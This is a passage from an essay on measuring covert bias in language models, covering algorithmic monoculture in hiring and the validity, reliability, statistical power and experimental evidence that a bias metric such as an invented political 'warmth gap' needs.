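But they also shared a bias against older applicants. People whose graduation dates put them over 45 were excluded 20.1% of the time, compared with 14.5% for people under 35. Race, gender and age together explained only 1.6% of the variance in the trained models' choices, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.13. That is a small effect by the standards of the IAT dispute, yet older applicants were nearly 40% more likely to be excluded. The forced choice between two people probably exaggerates the gap, as it did in other hiring tests, and Bone and colleagues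 used short profiles instead of full résumés.

Screening applicants out doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people find work. If ten employers have one vacancy each and all prefer the same candidate, that person can take only one job, and the other nine employers have to consider lower-ranked candidates. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) therefore focuses on who ends up with a job. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a theoretical model in which a shared algorithm makes employers worse off but applicants better off on average.

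This is a good objection to counting every rejection as a lost job, but it is less reassuring for people near the bottom of a ranking that employers share. When employers judge independently, an applicant undervalued by one has another chance with the next. If they share a ranking that places older applicants slightly too low, the same people lose out whenever there are too few jobs to reach them, even if total employment stays the same. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that replacing independent judgments with a shared ranking can even lower the average quality of the people hired.

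## What a covert-bias metric must show

No metric in the earlier sections has evidence for every step between a bias score and a harm. Such gaps are common in AI testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. About 53% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting.

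An invented metric can illustrate the full set of evidence. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot matched questions about two political parties, A and B, such as what each has done about housing. A second model rates the warmth of each answer from 0 to 100. The *warmth gap* is the average rating for party A minus the average for party B. If the answers average 62 for A and 58 for B, the warmth gap is 4 points.

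### State the claim

To claim that a gap of 4 points causes harm, researchers have to specify the harm, who suffers it and in which use of the model. One claim could be that undecided voters who ask this chatbot to compare the parties become more likely to vote for A than they would after a fair comparison. Another could be that journalists who use the chatbot to summarise press releases publish friendlier coverage of A. These claims involve different users and tasks, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have to check a measure's validity again whenever they use it in a new context.

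Wallach and colleagues also complain that AI researchers tend to go from a vague idea to a test without first defining what they want to measure. "Warmth" could mean praise, a friendly tone or the absence of criticism, and a model can describe a party's failures in a very friendly tone. People who know the subject often notice what a definition leaves out. One of their examples is a measure of demeaning text that misses the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", a word that a warmth score would count as a compliment.

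The researcher also has to decide what a fair score would be. If party A has just shortened hospital queues while B's leader is on trial, accurate answers will probably be warmer about A. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many disputes about fairness metrics are really disputes about values. Their best-known example is COMPAS, a score American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists called it unfair because it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer replied that it was fair because a high-risk label meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. When the groups' reoffending rates differ, a score like this can't meet both standards, and collecting more data won't settle which one matters more.

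One defensible standard for the warmth gap is how a bipartisan panel would answer the same questions. If the panel's answers had a gap of 0, all 4 points of the model's gap would be slant by that standard.

### Check that the score repeats

Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the score mostly measured something else.

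To avoid this, the researcher should reword the questions, swap the order in which the parties appear and run everything repeatedly. With a fixed budget, it's much better to use many wordings than to repeat one. Suppose the warmth gap varies with a standard deviation of 3 points between wordings and 6 points between runs of the same wording. The typical error from 200 runs is then:

- one wording, run 200 times: √(3² + 6²/200) = 3.0 points
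- 200 wordings, run once each: √((3² + 6²)/200) = 0.5 points

The first error is almost as large as the gap itself, and it also makes comparisons between models unreliable. If models' true gaps have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each wording affects each model differently, the score's reliability is 0.30 with one wording and 0.95 with 200. By the attenuation formula, a true correlation of 0.5 with a perfectly measured outcome would appear as 0.28 with one wording and 0.49 with 200.

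Gan and colleagues found a similar difference when they resampled their data to compare ways of spending 200 prompts per model. With a single template, scores differed from the result for all 360 templates by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and 20.6% of model pairs were ranked in the wrong order. When they spread the prompts at random across the templates, the average error fell to 1.9 points and the share of misordered pairs to 4.8%.

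The researcher also needs to check the grader, because the model that rates warmth may be biased toward party A. The researcher can remove the parties' names before grading and compare the model's ratings with ratings by people from both parties. Finally, the score needs a margin of error. Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

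### Compare the score with what the model does

Researchers should next test whether a model with a larger warmth gap also favours party A in realistic tasks. Someone other than the metric's creator should design those tasks, because a researcher who invents both can easily make them alike, as Bai and colleagues did on purpose.

In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) wrote sentences that give enough information to determine the right answer, whatever name appears in them. If a sentence says that a politician kept business ties secret, for instance, a model should flag a conflict of interest whoever the politician is. The researchers inserted the names of 984 politicians and had 16 models judge the sentences. The models tended to judge left-wing politicians more favourably than right-wing ones.

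Elbouanani and colleagues checked their invented sentences against real news articles, tweets and other texts. For one Llama 3 model, the bias scores from invented and real text correlated at 0.88 to 0.98. This is good evidence that invented text can replace real text within a task. Because each comparison used the same kind of task on both sides, it doesn't show that a model which misjudges sentences about a politician will also slant a comparison of two parties. The best test of the claim about undecided voters is to collect voters' real requests for party comparisons, have the model answer them, and ask judges from both parties which side each answer favours.

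The warmth gap should also outperform simpler measures, such as asking the model directly which party would govern better. Suppose that the direct question and the warmth gap each correlate with slanted comparisons at 0.5, and with each other at 0.8. Either one alone explains 25% of the variance in slanted comparisons, and both together explain (0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²), or about 28%. Adding the warmth gap to the direct question therefore explains only about 3 percentage points more of the variance, even though the two measures predict equally well on their own.

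A covert-bias metric must also show that it isn't just measuring general ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. In one of these benchmarks, BBQ, a model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym and then be asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be reasoning badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

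Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks agreed more when a language model graded both than when both were about the same concept. If one model grades both the warmth gap and the comparisons, the two scores may correlate because of how that model grades. Having people judge the comparisons would avoid this.

### Count the models

A study of this link can easily be too small to show anything. The table gives the smallest correlation that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level and the true correlation that a study has an 80% chance of detecting.

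| Independent models | Smallest significant r | True r detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 17 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 31 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 53 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 350 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Detecting a correlation of 0.15, about what Oswald and colleagues found for the race IAT, takes around 350 models. The usual formula for the number of models is n = (2.8 / z)² + 3, where z is a transformed version of the correlation, almost equal to it when the correlation is small. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detection.

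Nobody has 350 independent models. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models from only 31 model families, so they resampled whole families when they estimated uncertainty. If the models in each family were near copies, the table's row for 31 would be the right one for their study.

Splitting each model's results by topic doesn't solve the problem either. Ten models on 35 topics make 350 pairs of scores, but pairs from the same model resemble each other. If differences between models account for half the variance in both the warmth gap and the outcome, the 350 pairs give about as much information as 350 / (1 + 34 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 37, independent pairs. Lin recommends choosing the unit of analysis before running the study, partly to keep researchers from counting related results as independent.

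All this matters only for ranking models by their warmth gaps. A researcher can find out whether one particular chatbot favours party A by collecting a few hundred of its comparisons and counting how many favour that party, which requires no correlation and no other models.

### Show people the slant that the model really has

Suppose the chatbot's comparisons do favour party A, with a warmth gap of 4 points. An experimenter could test the effect on voters by instructing a model to praise A until the gap reaches 40 points. If this moves 5% of voters to A, a gap one-tenth the size won't necessarily move 0.5%. The real figure could be lower, because people may not respond to a slight slant at all, or higher, because they may resist a blatant slant and accept a slight one.

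A better test would randomly assign undecided voters to read either the chatbot's ordinary comparisons or versions that editors from both parties have corrected. The two versions should be equally long and contain the same facts, unless the claim is that the model leaves facts out. A third group could read the version with the 40-point gap. If even that group's preferences don't change, the experiment is probably flawed.

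The difficulty is that small slants need very large experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, a study needs:

people in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

If researchers also measure people's opinions before they read anything, they can adjust for differences that already existed. When opinions before and after correlate at 0.8, the first measurement explains 64% of the variance in the second, so researchers need only 36% as many people to get the same precision.

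| Effect to detect | People in each group | With a baseline correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | 121 | 44 |
| 0.20 SD | 392 | 141 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.034 SD | 13,600 | 4,900 |

The first and last rows show the effects of one open conversation and of covert argument in the eight-week experiment. With about 1,050 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, or 0.07 with a good baseline. If the true covert effect was 0.034, an experiment of that size would probably miss it.

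### Measure actions, and measure again later

The claim is about votes, so a survey of how warmly people feel about party A would test it poorly. Someone who has just read warm words about A might repeat them in a survey but still vote as they always have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against outcome measures like this, which are easy to score but don't capture what researchers want to know.

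Ballots are secret, so researchers can't see how people vote. They can ask people whom they voted for, or offer them a choice that costs them money, such as giving part of a bonus to one of the parties. Hackenburg and colleagues used real donations to charity in this way.

Measuring outcomes of this kind takes even more people. When about half of each group would choose party A anyway, an experiment needs about 39,000 people per group to detect a shift of 1 percentage point. A baseline also helps less if the participants haven't made a similar choice before.

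The researchers should then contact everyone again after several weeks, because effects on opinion fade. If only 15% of an effect remains, detecting it takes 1/0.15², or about 44, times as many people as detecting the original. Detecting an effect of 0.36 standard deviations takes 121 people per group on the day, and about 5,400 once it has faded to 0.054. If 30% of people don't answer the second survey, a study that needs 13,600 per group has to recruit about 19,400. If the slanted version annoys party B's supporters so much that they quit, the remaining groups will no longer be comparable.

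The second survey should ask people what they think and how sure they are, because a voter who has become less sure of a view may be easier to persuade with the next advert.

### Find out how often people meet the slant

Even if slanted comparisons sway the people who read them, they do little harm if hardly anyone asks for a comparison. An estimate of the votes at stake therefore needs the share of users who ask and an effect measured on people like them. These users are probably less decided than other users, so an experiment on a cross-section of voters could understate the effect on them.

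Bias benchmarks can't supply the exposure figure, even when their questions are realistic. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write questions, keep those that drew the most biased answers, and vary them to draw out more bias. In one question, a co-founder asks for an email proposing how three founders should split their company's shares. Grok 4 suggested 40% for the user when he was a man, and an equal 33% each when she was a woman. Founders do ask for such emails, and the difference could cost one of them a lot of money. But the researchers chose the questions because they produced bias, so the average score can't show how often ordinary users receive biased answers. Gan and colleagues' benchmark can't show this either, because it gives every type of prompt equal weight, however rarely people use it.

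The best source is a random sample of real conversations. The sample has to be large because the most important questions may be rare. If users ask whom to vote for in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 250,000 will contain about 25 such conversations, give or take 10. Developers hold the conversations, so outside researchers need either the developers' cooperation or volunteers willing to share their chat histories.

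### Lower the score and see what changes

Training the warmth gap away might not help anyone, because the gap may be a by-product of whatever slants the comparisons. The model might then use equally warm words about both parties and still list five achievements for A and two for B. Jacobs and Wallach describe the same problem in schools, where scoring teachers by their pupils' test results encouraged teaching to the test.

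The developer should therefore repeat the realistic comparisons after the training, with questions and judges that were not used in it. If the comparisons are now balanced, the repair has worked on the model. The developer should also check for side effects, such as vaguer answers or more refusals.

Lin's workflow requires interventions on a model's internal workings only for claims about the mechanisms behind its behaviour. But anyone who claims that a lower bias score will mean less harm is also making a causal claim, and should have to test it by changing the score and measuring whether harm changes too.

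Repeating the experiment on voters is harder. If the original slant moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the repair removes half of that, the two versions of the model differ in their effect by 0.017, and the study needs about 54,000 people in each group to detect the difference. For slants this small, researchers will usually be able to measure only the change in the model's behaviour.

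### What a null result can show

Because the samples needed are this large, many studies will be too small to find a significant effect. To tell those studies from ones that show the slant is harmless, researchers have to decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter. If they wait until the results are in, the developer can call anything below 0.2 standard deviations trivial and a critic can insist that 0.01 matters.

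Suppose the researchers settle on 0.05 standard deviations, which is about 2.5 percentage points when voters are evenly split. They should then look at the whole confidence interval:

| 95% confidence interval for the effect | What it means |
|---|---|
| −0.03 to 0.04 | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |
| −0.04 to 0.12 | The study can't tell |
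| 0.06 to 0.14 | There is an effect, and it matters |

The first and third intervals both include zero, so reporting only significance would make them look the same. A study needs about 8,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of getting an interval entirely between −0.05 and 0.05 when the true effect is zero, or about 3,000 if it adjusts for a baseline measure that has a 0.8 correlation with the outcome.

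By this standard, the eight-week experiment is inconclusive about small effects, because the rough interval for its covert chatbot, from −0.05 to 0.12, includes values on both sides of 0.05. The interval does rule out an effect as large as 0.2. So the experiment is good evidence that covert slant in ordinary use doesn't change minds on a large scale, but we can't conclude much from it about whether such slant could change the result of a very close election.

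Null correlations should also be reported with confidence intervals. If eight models show a correlation of exactly 0 between warmth gap and slanted comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.7. Ruling out a correlation of 0.3 takes at least 44 independent models, and the questionnaire study by Jung and colleagues had 16.

### Whether to wait for proof

One good objection to this is that discrimination can be wrong whether or not it changes an outcome. In another of Staab and colleagues' questions, a parent says that a teacher asked them to repeat themselves, and wants a script for future meetings. One model's script had a white parent offer to rephrase or slow down, but had a Hispanic parent say they sometimes needed help communicating and ask for an interpreter. The parent had not mentioned any trouble with English. Many people would find that insulting even if the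 next meeting went well.

The other objection is that the evidence could take too long to collect. An experiment with 27,000 people and a follow-up survey could take most of a year, and by then the company may have replaced the model. If developers don't have to fix anything until the evidence is complete, every extra requirement gives them another reason to do nothing.

The first objection is right, but it changes the claim rather than removing the need for evidence. If the wrong lies in treating the Hispanic parent differently, then the different treatment is the thing to demonstrate. Researchers have to show that it happens reliably and in requests that people really make. They don't need to show that anyone's opinion or grades changed. A score from a list of paired words wouldn't be enough, though, because nobody is treated in any way by a list of words. (The argument is also weaker for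 the warmth gap, since a political party has less of a claim to equal warmth than a person has to equal respect.)

The answer to the second objection depends on what people do with the score. As an *early warning*, a score tells a developer where to look. As an *estimate of harm*, it tells the public or a court how much damage a model does. These uses need very different amounts of evidence:

| Use of the warmth gap | Evidence it needs |
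|---|---|
| Choosing which answers a person should review | A clear claim and a repeatable score |
| Saying that the model favours party A | The above, plus realistic comparisons |
| Saying that it changes voters' minds | The above, plus an experiment with the real slant |
| Estimating how many votes it moves | The above, plus actions, follow-up and exposure |
| Promising that a lower score will reduce the harm | The above, plus a test of what happens when the score falls |

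An early warning can be wrong often and still be useful. Suppose a chatbot gives slanted comparisons on 10 of 100 issues, and the warmth gap flags 8 of those 10 along with 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of the 26 flagged issues, or 31%, have a real problem. A developer could still find 8 of the 10 slanted issues by reviewing 26 issues instead of 100. But a newspaper that reported all 26 as slanted would be wrong about 18 of them.

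Wallach and colleagues say that measurements used for high-stakes purposes should meet a higher standard of evidence. That is right for estimates of harm, but high stakes are also a reason to start repairs sooner if they are easy and unlikely to make the answers worse. Rewriting a lopsided comparison meets both conditions. Training a model to be equally warm about every party, whatever each has done, may not, because it could make the model's answers less accurate.

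An early warning also can't show that a model is safe. In the example, the warmth gap missed 2 of the 10 slanted issues, and a developer who reviewed only the flagged issues would never find those two. Also reviewing a random sample of the 74 unflagged issues would give some idea of how many slanted issues the metric misses.
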